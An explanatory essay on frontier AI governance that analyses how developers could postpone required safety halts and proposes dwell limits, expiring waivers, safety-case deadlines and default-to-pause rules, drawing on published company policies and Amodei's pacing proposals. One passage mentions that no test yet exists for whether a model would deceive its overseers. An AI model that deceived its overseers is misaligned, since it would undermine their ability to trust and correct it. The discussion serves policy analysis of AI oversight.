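# Deadlines, time limits and default-to-pause rules for AI halts

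## How a required AI halt can be put off without end

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The companies that develop them publish policies on the most serious risks, such as help with building a biological weapon. In many of these policies, the company promises that if a model becomes dangerous before adequate protections are in place, it will stop work on the model until they are. Such a halt, called a pause if it is meant to be temporary, may cover training, internal use or release.

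Deadlines, time limits and default-to-pause rules are proposals for making a required halt happen on time. They address a common weakness in company policies, which may state the condition for stopping but not how long the developer can continue while it tries to avoid that condition.

### Thresholds, safeguards and ladders

The promises take an "if-then" form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example in which, if a developer finds that its model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then it will add stronger security, release controls and real-time monitoring. The "if" is a capability threshold, which is a level of ability set in advance at which existing protections are no longer enough, and the "then" is a required safeguard.

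Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used both terms in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). One threshold was a model's ability to help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy weapons of this kind. A model that reached it needed safeguards against misuse by customers and against theft of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model.

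A trigger ladder is an ordered set of such thresholds, called rungs, each with stricter safeguards than the one below and with a halt at the top. Real policies contain such ladders, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) shows by comparing extracts from twelve of them. (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.) Meta would not release a model at its "high" level of risk, and would stop developing one at its "critical" level if it could not reduce the risk. OpenAI required safeguards before release at its lower threshold and during development at its upper one.

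The activity that a halt stops depends on the danger. Stopping release keeps a model away from people who would misuse it, but the developer can still use it in-house. Stopping training matters when thieves could take the weights, or when the model's own behaviour is dangerous and has to be caught during training. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, set a different response for each case: restricting release if protection against misuse is inadequate, and pausing further development if security is inadequate. Two companies can therefore both promise a halt but mean to stop different activities.

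### One ladder and four ways to avoid the top of it

A hypothetical developer uses a three-level scale for a single danger, which is that its model could help someone make a known pathogen. The required safeguards are a filter on the model's answers that outside experts fail to defeat in a month of trying, and security good enough to stop a criminal gang from stealing the weights.

| Rung | Condition | What the developer must do |
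|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning | The model passes half of a set of laboratory-planning tests | Tell the regulator, and start building the required safeguards to a dated plan |
| 2. Interim measures | The model passes nearly all the tests and the required safeguards are not ready | Block all virology questions from unvetted customers, and move the weights to an isolated network |
| 3. Halt | The developer cannot put the required safeguards in place | Stop training, internal use and release until it can |

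The model reaches rung 2 on 1 March. The developer applies the interim measures, which are temporary, partial safeguards, and keeps selling the model. In June the filter still fails, and the engineers expect to fix it by September. In September they expect to fix it by the new year. Rung 3 applies only if the developer *cannot* build the safeguards, and there is no particular day on which that becomes true. Two years later the developer still hasn't built them, but it is still selling the model and has broken no rule.

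Suppose the people who drafted the ladder had foreseen this and allowed six months at rung 2. On 1 September the developer asks the regulator for a waiver, which is permission to continue without meeting a requirement. It asks for only three months and points out that hospitals would lose a tool they depend on. The regulator agrees, and in December the developer asks again. Each time, the regulator must choose between three more months of a risk that has so far harmed nobody and a disruption that would start immediately. Eight such waivers add up to a two-year delay that nobody requested or approved as a whole.

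The dated plan from rung 1 consists of safeguard milestones, which are dated steps that an outsider can check, such as a working filter by May, an attack on it by outside experts in July, and the full system in September. If the filter arrives in July instead, the developer can move the attack to October and the full system to the new year, with no other consequence. A milestone can also be weakened when it is delayed, for instance if the developer's own staff take over the attack from the outside experts.

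A halt can also be put off when every step happens on schedule. The outside experts might get past the filter in 3 of 40 attempts and disagree about whether the answers they obtained would help a beginner. Whether the filter passes then depends on who bears the burden of proof, the duty to produce convincing evidence. With evidence this unclear, the developer carries on if the regulator has to prove danger, and stops if it has to prove safety itself. The same problem can arise in deciding whether a model has reached the threshold at all, since mixed test results can let a developer conclude that it hasn't.

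If a deadline arrives and nobody has decided anything, the default rule determines whether work continues. Under default-to-proceed, work continues unless someone with authority stops it, while under default-to-pause, it stops unless someone with authority permits it.

None of this requires bad faith. The engineers may sincerely believe in each new date, and the interim measures may protect the public about as well as the full safeguards would, in which case the delay does little harm. But the ladder treats harmless and dangerous delays the same way.

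### What the published policies allowed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force from March of that year, left the first of these gaps open. If a model needed the higher set of safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), and the company could not implement them immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were in place. The same sentence appears in Version 2.2, which replaced Version 2.1 in May.

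Version 2.2 sets no maximum time for that promise, though it does set time limits for other things. Anthropic aimed to finish testing a notably more capable model within about a month, treated six months of accumulated improvements as a reason to test again, and committed to re-approving its full ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. The policy uses only the word "promptly" to specify timing for the period between finding that a model needs those safeguards and having them in place.

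The clause required interim measures to give the same level of assurance as ASL-3 while being faster or simpler to implement. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, had to approve them and share the plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board. If no interim measure would do, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, where security was the problem, delete the weights, though it expected to need such steps rarely. It would also stop training any model at least as capable as the one in question until it met the ASL-3 security standard. This training ban is a real halt, and it works without a time limit because it lasts until the safeguard exists. But Anthropic could keep using and selling the model it had already trained indefinitely if two company officers judged the interim measures good enough.

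Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well short of it. The closest thing to a waiver was a footnote that allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The footnote sets no date for restoring the safeguards.

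The policy's change log also shows that in March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. Anthropic's reasons were that thresholds do not fall naturally into levels and that the rule added needless complexity. That may well be right, but the change removed a point at which outsiders could have checked whether preparations for the next level were on schedule. The policy had also not yet set out what the next standard, ASL-4, would consist of.

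*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, December 2025, later revised) graded the policies of twelve AI developers, and Anthropic was among the stronger performers. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One researcher gave the first scores for three of the four areas covered, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed all four. A policy scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% if it gives limited information, and 50% if it sets out a structured approach with important gaps. "We will" earns a higher score than "we may consider".

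One of the 65 criteria is whether a developer has a policy that, if it cannot achieve the required safeguards, it will pause development until its controls are sufficient. No developer scored above 50% on this criterion.

| Score on the commitment to put development on hold | Developers |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |
| 25% | Amazon, G42, Magic, Microsoft, NVIDIA |
| 10% | Google DeepMind, Naver |
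| 0% | Cohere |

The four leading companies fell short for different reasons. Stelling and colleagues faulted Anthropic for the weaker language of its interim-risk clause. OpenAI promised to halt development at its top threshold but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Meta's promise applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a danger that other tools already posed would not trigger it. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. Stelling and colleagues also noted that executives usually have final authority. At OpenAI, for example, the leadership can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards, so the company can in effect grant itself a waiver.

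These grades apply to documents, and a company can do more or less than it publishes. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its policy had led people to expect. The grades also involve judgment, and careful readers can evidently disagree about whether a company has promised to stop. METR recorded only whether each policy contained a given element, and it found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. Google DeepMind is one of those eight but scored 10% with SaferAI, while xAI is not among them but shares SaferAI's top score.

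The SaferAI criterion does not specify how long a developer may continue before the hold begins. None of the halting clauses that METR quotes sets a maximum time for working without the required safeguards, either. Microsoft, for example, would pause "until the point at which mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk", but the clause gives no deadline for starting the pause. METR quotes only extracts, so one of the policies could set a limit elsewhere.

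A developer that writes its own policy can revise it, including any deadline it sets. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracked 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive policy versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The exact figure deserves some caution because a language model did the first round of coding, no second person coded the material independently, and changes that strengthened a commitment in some ways but weakened it in others counted as weakenings. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy version that Stelling and colleagues had graded, which contained the interim-risk clause, with one that no longer commits the company to pausing on its own.

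### Four remedies and four positions

Each gap in the invented ladder has a proposed remedy. For interim measures with no end date, the remedy is a dwell limit, the maximum time a developer may stay at a rung on those measures. (A waiting period is a minimum time before the developer may take the next step.) A sunset clause is meant to address endless renewal by ending a waiver on a set date unless someone renews it. Automatic escalation addresses slipping milestones by making a stricter requirement take effect automatically when the developer misses one. For unclear evidence, the remedy is a deadline for the developer to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

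Supporters of binding dates want some or all of these remedies, with a default-to-pause rule as a backstop. Others would let the developer decide the timing and have it publish goals that outsiders can hold it to. A third group would set a deadline for the government reviewer's decision instead of for the developer. The last group would halt work first and then settle the conditions for resuming it.

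## The case for a time limit at each rung and a date for proving safety

In the invented ladder, the developer kept selling its model for two years because rung 2 had no end date. With a time limit of, say, six months, the halt at rung 3 would begin if the required safeguards were still not in place at the end of that period.

One reason to want such a date is that interim measures leave some risk every month, and the risk adds up. If they left a 1% chance of serious misuse each month (an invented figure), the chance would be about 6% over six months and 21% over two years. A limit also gives the developer a reason to work on the filter promptly, because each month of delay brings the company closer to losing the product. Without a limit, it could postpone the work, save its engineers' time and lose nothing.

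### Writing a dwell limit that is hard to evade

A six-month limit on its own would be easy to get around. The rule also has to specify when the clock starts, what stops it, whether a new model resets it, who decides that the developer may leave the rung, and what happens on the last day. The design below gives one possible answer to each question for the invented ladder.

The developer runs the tests, so if the clock starts when the developer finds that its model has crossed the threshold, it can delay the start by postponing the tests or calling a mixed result inconclusive. It is safer to start the clock at whichever comes first: a test result over the threshold, an outside evaluator's report that the model has crossed it, or the due date of a compulsory test that the developer failed to run.

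Compulsory tests need a timetable, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed something close to one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for a law on frontier AI companies. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, reports that he would have these companies assess a model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Each of those events has a date, so a regulator could tell when an assessment was late.

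The clock stops when the required safeguards are in place and someone independent has confirmed it. If the developer withdraws the model, the clock should pause but not reset. Otherwise the developer could withdraw its model on 31 August, relaunch it two weeks later and begin another six months. Retraining the model so that it can no longer plan the dangerous laboratory work would also be a legitimate way off the rung, provided that an outsider repeats the tests that put the model there.

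New models make the time limit harder to apply. If each model has its own six-month limit, a developer can avoid ever reaching it by releasing a successor every five months and retiring the old model. The company would then be selling a dangerous model without the required filter the whole time, and each version would be more capable than the last. All models above the threshold therefore have to share one limit, which starts with the first of them. A model released five months later would have one month left. That is severe, but the developer has already had five months to build the filter and chose to release another model without it.

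A new time limit makes more sense when the developer finished the filter, an outsider confirmed that it worked, and a later model gets round it. The developer has then met its obligation once and has a new problem to solve.

Anthropic's earlier policy let two company officers approve interim measures. If the same officers also decided when the safeguards were ready and the developer could leave the rung, the dwell limit would do little more than set a date for their approval. Amodei's outline contains some alternatives. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) lists mandatory testing by government or licensed third parties, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies with access like an employee's.

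Either kind of outsider could certify the safeguards, but only with enough evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI at thezvi, asks who would decide what a company's risk report must contain and whether it is good enough. He also says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that METR assessed how fast Anthropic's models were improving even though the company withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons.

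A time limit at each rung would give the evaluator more leverage. An evaluator working at the developer's invitation can only report that evidence is missing. If the developer needs the evaluator's certificate to keep selling its product, it risks losing those sales by withholding evidence.

Under default-to-pause, the halt begins on the last day of the time limit, without anyone having to find the developer at fault or even hold a meeting. Nuclear plants already work under time limits of this sort when safety equipment is out of service. For the AI ladder, the halt would have to explicitly cover sales, internal use and the training of any model at least as capable. The rule would also need an exception for work on the safeguards themselves, since a developer has to run its model to test a filter on it. Customers would need warning too. If the hospitals in the example learn in July that they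 may lose the tool in September, they have time to arrange a substitute, and the developer has a weaker argument for a waiver.

### Maximum and minimum times

Amodei also proposes a time limit in his essay, but it is a minimum. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, before they can do so without human involvement or understanding.

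For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security work can go ahead. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Amodei recommends a longer period and that Anthropic may extend its own over time. According to Parekh, Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps, which also include delaying its next training run, as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

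A waiting period and a dwell limit can both run for 90 days and have opposite effects.

| | Waiting period | Dwell limit |
|---|---|---|
| What it sets | The earliest day for the next step | The last day on interim measures |
| If time runs out and nobody has decided anything | Work may go ahead | Work stops |
| Effect of an extension | Work waits for longer | Work continues for longer |

The power to extend therefore needs different handling for waiting periods and dwell limits. An agency can lengthen a waiting period to add caution when a new model looks worrying, but if it can repeatedly lengthen a dwell limit, it can remove the limit altogether. A waiting period also ends automatically, so the developer moves on after 90 days even if the agency is short of staff or cannot decide.

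A law could contain both rules, since each prevents something the other allows. Under the 90-day wait alone, the developer in the example could wait after every new model and still sell all of them without the filter for two years. If the law had only a dwell limit, the developer could use a new model to help build the next one within hours of finishing training, before anyone had studied it. With both rules, if training ended and the model crossed the threshold on 1 March, the developer could not use it to improve other models until 30 May, and could not use it at all after 1 September unless the required safeguards were ready.

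Critics of the 14-day trial have focused on its length. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposes that there are six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days. He also assumes no progress during the waits, which is generous to Anthropic because its staff can continue capability research with older models.

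With the longer waiting period, six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months. In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. If Häggström's guess of six generations is right, Amodei's legal proposal could plausibly provide about as much time as he thinks is needed, while Anthropic's own trial would provide less than a quarter of a year. Häggström's complaint that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do therefore has some force.

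### How long a developer should be allowed to stay

A limit has to be long enough for a competent developer to build the safeguards and short enough that the danger does not outgrow the interim measures. These requirements can conflict.

One way to estimate how fast the danger might grow is to use a model's task horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In a June 2026 post called *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said the horizon was doubling roughly every four months. If the doubling time is *d* and the developer stays at a rung for time *t*, the horizon at the frontier grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). The table gives this factor for doubling times of four months and two months.

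| Time at the rung | Growth if the horizon doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every two months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 90 days | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| Six months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| One year | 8 times | 64 times |
| Two years | 64 times | About 4,100 times |

At the four-month pace, by the end of a six-month limit the best models could do tasks nearly three times as long as they could at the start. After the two years in the example, the tasks would be 64 times as long, and any interim measures from the developer's first week would have been designed for the abilities of a much earlier model.

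The growth is in the frontier as a whole. A finished model does not become 2.8 times as capable in six months, although customers may find better ways to use it. A developer's products become more capable when the developer replaces one model with the next, which is another reason not to let a new model reset the clock. A developer that kept selling the same model and trained nothing stronger would have a fair argument for a longer limit.

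The faster column allows for the possibility that progress speeds up. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers what might hold back AI systems that speed up AI research, such as diminishing returns to new software ideas, the need to retrain models from scratch and the computing cost of experiments. It concludes that none of these bottlenecks is decisive and that a period of dramatically faster progress is a real possibility. It adds that such a period might come just as extremely dangerous capabilities emerge and older alignment techniques stop working. There is already some evidence of acceleration. According to Reuters, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That help may already account for part of the four-month figure, so METR's finding alone does not justify halving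 it.

The task horizon is also a poor measure of danger. It measures the length of the tasks a model can manage, and a model that can do longer tasks may be no better at virology. It requires the model to succeed only half the time, so it leaves out reliability, which might matter a great deal to someone following instructions in a laboratory. Risk also need not rise in proportion to ability. It could stay flat for a year and then jump when models master the one step that amateurs always get wrong. The horizon also doesn't account for improvements in defence, such as better filters that engineers may build with the help of better models. The arithmetic is useful for comparing one time limit with another, but it cannot establish that a six-month limit is safe or that a twelve-month limit is unsafe.

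A regulator could instead choose the most growth it will accept and calculate the time limit from that. If it will accept a doubling, the limit is four months at the current pace and two months at the faster pace. Nobody knows the pace in advance, so to protect against a sudden acceleration, the limit could expire on a fixed date or when the developer's newest model shows a set increase in ability, whichever is earlier. But this would give the developer another measurement to dispute, and much of the appeal of a fixed date is that nobody can argue about whether it has arrived.

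Some safeguards may take longer to build than any of these limits allow. A filter might take four months, but security against professional thieves can mean moving to new buildings and replacing hardware. If that takes 18 months and the limit is six, a developer that starts at rung 2 will face a year's halt. A supporter of dwell limits can answer that the developer should have started at rung 1, when it had its first warning, and that the prospect of a halt gives it a reason to. This works only if the warning comes early enough. If the horizon doubles every four months, a threshold set at a quarter of the dangerous level gives eight months' notice. Adding the six months at rung 2 brings the total to 14, which is still too short. The rungs would have to be further apart, or the developer would have to begin the slowest work before any test required it.

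A fixed period can have side effects too. Some developers may use all six months even when they could have finished in three. Others may rush out a weak filter in the last week. Dated milestones within the period would help with the first problem. Independent certification would help with the second, because the time limit would keep running until a filter was certified.

### Who loses when the evidence is unclear

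Certification again raises the problem of small test samples, as in the invented ladder, where outside experts got past the filter in 3 of 40 attempts (7.5%). Suppose the rule requires a filter that experts defeat less than 10% of the time. With only 40 attempts, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to about 20% (a 95% confidence interval), so neither the regulator nor the developer can show whether the filter meets the standard.

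The burden of proof decides cases like this one, but it has no effect when the evidence is overwhelming in either direction. The range of cases it decides depends on how much confidence the rule demands. Suppose whoever bears the burden must show that its claim is at least 90% likely to be true. If the regulator has to prove danger, work continues until the safeguards are at least 90% likely to be inadequate. If the developer has to prove safety, work stops unless they are at least 90% likely to be adequate. The two rules give opposite results when the probability that the safeguards are adequate is between 10% and 90%. For a new technology with few agreed tests, a large share of cases could fall within that range.

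The argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is partly practical. The developer has the model, the test results and the engineers, and it can pay for more attempts on the filter. It also earns money while the question stays open. If the regulator had to prove danger, the developer would do best by producing as little evidence as possible.

The heads of both leading American companies have moved some way towards this view. The day Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, published their own proposal for common standards. Its second principle is that "progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". A developer that could not demonstrate this would not be entitled to go further, so unclear evidence would count against the developer. Altman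 and Brockman concede that the standards will take some judgment to interpret. They set no date, and Diario TI notes that they give government no specific role.

Amodei's fifth principle also concerns thresholds. According to Diario TI, he prefers it to a cap on computing power. An agency such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, would set capability levels. A model that passed one without a matching improvement in safety could not proceed to training or deployment. Diario TI notes that Amodei proposes no values for these levels, and its account mentions no deadline.

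How far this principle shifts the burden depends on what stops a model that falls short, and the published summaries differ on this. Parekh writes that the thresholds themselves would block a model without matching safety gains, which would be default-to-pause. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes a power for regulators to stop models that do not meet the requirements. That would be default-to-proceed, because the developer could carry on if the agency were slow or timid.

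A rule without a date, such as Anthropic's old ban on training stronger models, can still hold back work that has not started. The difficulty is with models that already exist, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, when it is already past the threshold and perhaps in use. If a developer must prove such a model safe but has no deadline, it can truthfully say that the proof is on its way.

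Supporters of binding dates therefore want a deadline for the safety case as well as a burden of proof. In the example, the developer might have to submit its safety case by 1 July, four months after reaching rung 2, so that the certifier has two months to examine it and ask for more evidence. If the case is late, or the evidence is still unclear on 1 September, the halt begins. Unless the certifier has a deadline too, its backlog could cause a halt that isn't the developer's fault.

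Without a date or an outside judge, even a sincere promise to stop can leave the burden of proof on those who say AI is dangerous. Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Under that promise, Anthropic continues until its own leaders change their minds. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no reason to think he would notice if he were wrong.

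### Whether a demand for proof amounts to a ban

An obvious objection is that nobody can prove an AI model safe. Amodei himself writes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero". If proof is impossible, a law that requires a developer to prove its model safe by September in effect bans the model from September.

The objection is correct if the rule demands literal proof, as the filter example shows. If experts attack the filter 29 times and fail every time, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that such attacks would succeed less than 10% of the time. To claim less than 1%, it needs 299 failures in a row, and to claim less than 0.1%, about 3,000. No number of failures establishes a rate of zero. These figures also assume that the attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers would do, and a clever attacker may find a method that none of the experts considered.

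But the same figures show that a standard can be demanding and still possible to meet. A law can require fewer than 1% at 95% confidence. Amodei has elsewhere compared frontier models with cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill large numbers of people if they are badly designed. He would model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator, and aircraft regulators do not require manufacturers to show that a crash is impossible.

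A standard can also require developers to demonstrate something narrower than general safety. Altman and Brockman suggest that the test for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the model. A safety case likewise covers only a stated use, so a developer that cannot defend selling its model to everyone might still be able to defend selling it to vetted hospitals.

A simple calculation gives a starting point for deciding how far below certainty to set the standard. Let *C* be the loss from halting a model, *H* the harm if it continues with inadequate safeguards, and *p* the probability that the safeguards are adequate. Continuing is better when (1 − *p*) × *H* is less than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than 1 − *C*/*H*. If *H* is 20 times *C*, the developer should have to show that its safeguards are 95% likely to be adequate. If *H* is 1,000 times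 *C*, the figure is 99.9%.

The disagreement about bans is therefore largely about *H*. Someone who has in mind a serious but limited disaster will set a standard that a good developer could meet, while someone who thinks human extinction is at stake will put *H* so high that the required confidence is close to certainty, which no developer's evidence could support. Some people don't object to a standard that no developer could meet. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently, and that Casar responded to Amodei's essay by saying that AI too powerful for humans to control should be banned.

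For everyone else, the reply to the objection works only if the law states its standard in advance. If the law requires only "sufficient" safeguards, a cautious certifier can keep raising the requirement until it becomes the ban critics fear, and a lenient one can accept whatever the developer has ready by the deadline. A number such as 1% at 95% confidence prevents both, but only for dangers that can be measured. There is no similar test yet for whether a model would deceive its overseers, and it is uncertain whether developers could produce convincing evidence on such questions within a few months.

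## The case for waivers that expire and automatic escalation after missed milestones

A developer can miss a deadline for reasons most people would accept. Its outside experts might need two more weeks, or the hardware for the isolated network might arrive late. If the law allows no exceptions, the regulator has to take a tool away from hospitals over a short delay, and the legislature may respond by repealing the whole rule. A supporter of binding dates can therefore accept waivers, as long as each one expires. Missed milestones need their own rule, because a developer that falls behind in May should face some consequence before September.

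### The parts of a waiver

The regulator in the invented ladder granted eight three-month waivers in a row. Each had an end date, but nothing made the next one harder to get. Whether a waiver ends in practice also depends on what it covers, who grants it, what evidence a renewal needs, how many renewals are allowed, and whether the developer may carry on while an application is pending.

Senator Ted Cruz's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, deals with most of these terms. It would let agencies waive federal regulations so that companies can test or temporarily sell AI products. In February 2026, *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025*, an entry in the AGORA archive of AI laws, listed the bill as proposed but not enacted. The bill's stated purpose is to encourage AI development, so it favours applicants more than a waiver from a required halt should.

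| Part of the waiver | SANDBOX Act | A stricter design for the invented ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The federal rules named in the waiver | One missing safeguard, and only for users whom a halt would seriously harm, such as hospitals |
| Length | Two years | 90 days |
| Who grants it | The agency responsible for the rule, though the director of the White House science office can overrule a refusal | A board separate from the regulator that supervises the developer |
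| Evidence for renewal | The director must renew unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken the terms and cannot correct this | Milestones completed since the last waiver, and new tests of the interim measures |
| Renewals | Up to four, or ten years in all | Up to two, or 270 days in all |
| If nobody decides | After 90 days, the director presumes that the agency does not object to a first application | The waiver ends on its date, even if an application is pending |

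A narrow scope reduces the risk while the waiver lasts and leaves fewer customers to lobby for its renewal. Who grants the waiver is more contentious. According to Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*, the advocacy group Public Citizen called the White House power to overrule agencies unprecedented and objected that an agency's silence would produce an automatic waiver. The bill's text is slightly milder than that, because after 90 days the director "may proceed with the application" but does not have to approve it. Cruz said when he announced the bill that a sandbox "is not a free pass".

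The bill also contains a small version of the gap at rung 2. If a company breaks the terms of its waiver, the director must give it 30 days to fix the violation, "or additional 30-day periods if the Director considers it appropriate". The bill doesn't limit the number of these periods, and the director can choose not to revoke the waiver even after the last one.

If a waiver stays in force while the board considers a renewal, a developer can gain time by applying on the last day, and a slow board can extend the waiver without making a decision. A stricter design would require the developer to apply at least 30 days before the waiver expires and the board to answer by the expiry date. If the board didn't answer, the waiver would end. Losing the waiver this way would be hard on a developer that applied on time, so the board would need enough staff to meet its deadline.

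### Why the number of renewals needs a cap

Suppose a waiver lasts *T* days and each request to renew it succeeds with probability *p*. The second term happens with probability *p*, the third with probability *p*², and so on, so the expected total length is *T* × (1 + *p* + *p*² + …), which equals *T*/(1 − *p*). A 90-day waiver that the board renews nine times out of ten lasts 900 days on average, or about two and a half years. About one in eight such waivers last more than five years.

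With a cap of two renewals, the same waiver ends after 270 days at the latest.

| Chance that each renewal succeeds | Average length without a cap | Average length with a cap of two renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 180 days | 158 days |
| 75% | 360 days | 208 days |
| 90% | 900 days | 244 days |
| 95% | 1,800 days | 257 days |
| 99% | 9,000 days (about 25 years) | 267 days |

Without a cap, a board that approves 95% of renewals allows, on average, twice as much time as one that approves 90%, although an observer could hardly tell the two boards apart after a dozen decisions. The cap nearly removes the difference in time allowed.

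Shorter terms help less than they seem to, because a board will probably grant 30 days more readily than 90. At a 90% renewal rate, 30-day waivers would last 300 days on average, compared with 900 for 90-day waivers. But if the renewal rate for 30-day waivers rose to about 97%, they would also last about 900 days on average.

Treating *p* as constant is a simplification. A board might lose patience, so *p* would fall with each request. Or it might find refusal harder each time, because it has already accepted the same excuse and more customers now depend on the product.

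A cap also has to be short relative to how fast the danger grows. The SANDBOX Act's waivers last two years. If each renewal had a 95% chance of success, a waiver would last 40 years on average without a cap, and about nine years with the bill's ten-year maximum. Nine years is still very long for a technology that changes as fast as frontier AI. A developer could also evade any cap by applying for a "new" waiver for its next model, so the cap, like the time limit at rung 2, has to cover all the developer's models that lack the same safeguard.

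The drawback of a cap is that it sometimes forces a halt when the developer is a week from finishing. A supporter can reply that by then the developer will have had six months at rung 2 and another nine under waivers.

### What an expiry date changes

An expiring waiver and an open-ended one can permit the same conduct, but they differ in who has to act to change the outcome. Gersen (2007) argues this about laws in general in *Temporary Legislation*. Temporary and permanent laws "differ only in their respective default rules", but passing legislation takes so much effort that the default often decides the result.

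The first US Congress debated whether a law taxing imports should expire. Elbridge Gerry argued that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block its repeal. If the law had an expiry date, either could instead block its renewal.

A sunset clause therefore favours whoever prefers the rule that returns when the clause takes effect. An expiring safety waiver favours people who want the safeguard, whereas an expiring safety requirement would favour the developer. The Great American AI Act, a draft law in Congress, would suspend state laws on how companies build AI models. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the suspension would last three years unless Congress renewed it. If Congress did nothing, the states could again enforce their own rules.

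Supporters of sunset clauses also claim that renewal improves decisions. Alexander Hamilton defended the two-year limit on army funding in the US Constitution by arguing that legislators would have to reconsider the army and vote on it in public, giving the opposition a chance to warn the public. Gersen adds that temporary laws are most useful when the first decision is likely to be wrong, as with newly recognised risks. But he doubts that Hamilton's argument always holds, because legislators may pass a temporary law more easily and examine it less closely when they renew it. A regulator might likewise grant a poorly justified waiver because it lasts only 90 days.

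Kysar (2011) is more sceptical, arguing in *Lasting Legislation* that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. A legislature can indeed renew a law without learning anything. But the law can bar a board from renewing a safety waiver unless outsiders have attacked the interim measures again and published the results. The expiry date then prompts a test that gives the board new information.

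There is some evidence that the design of an expiry rule matters. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a study of US states which found the most consistent gains where sunsets applied to whole agencies. Sunsets on individual rules could also help, but the dates were symbolic without real legislative oversight and a default under which the rule lapses. The study measured associations in state regulation, so it gives only indirect support for a rule about AI waivers.

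The chance of renewal also depends on what happens if the waiver ends. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models how legislatures renew temporary laws and concludes that the outcome depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would replace the temporary one, not on the temporary policy itself. Applied to AI, this means a waiver whose only alternative is a total halt will have a high *p*, however poor the developer's case. The board can more easily refuse renewal if the alternative is a milder restriction.

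### A schedule of automatic escalation

Deadlines often fail to produce action on time, even when they are set by statute. *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester 2024) cites data showing that US federal agencies missed over 1,400 congressional deadlines between 1995 and 2014, more than half of the total. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (Bertelli and Doherty 2019) points out that agencies sometimes never issue the required regulation. These deadlines bind agencies rather than companies, but a developer's milestones have the same weakness if missing one leads only to a new date.

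Automatic escalation sets a specific consequence for each length of delay. Some developers already list suitable consequences but don't say when they would apply. Stelling and colleagues examined one policy that mentioned reducing access to a model, returning to an earlier version and, "as a last resort", removing the model from the market. They scored its commitment to pause at 25% at most because the company had not specified what would trigger a pause.

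In the invented ladder, the developer's first milestone is a working filter. If it is due on 1 May, a three-step schedule could run as follows.

| Delay | What takes effect | Date if the filter is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | No training run larger than the developer's largest so far | 15 May |
| 60 days | Only staff who build or test safeguards may use the model, and the developer may not take on new customers | 30 June |
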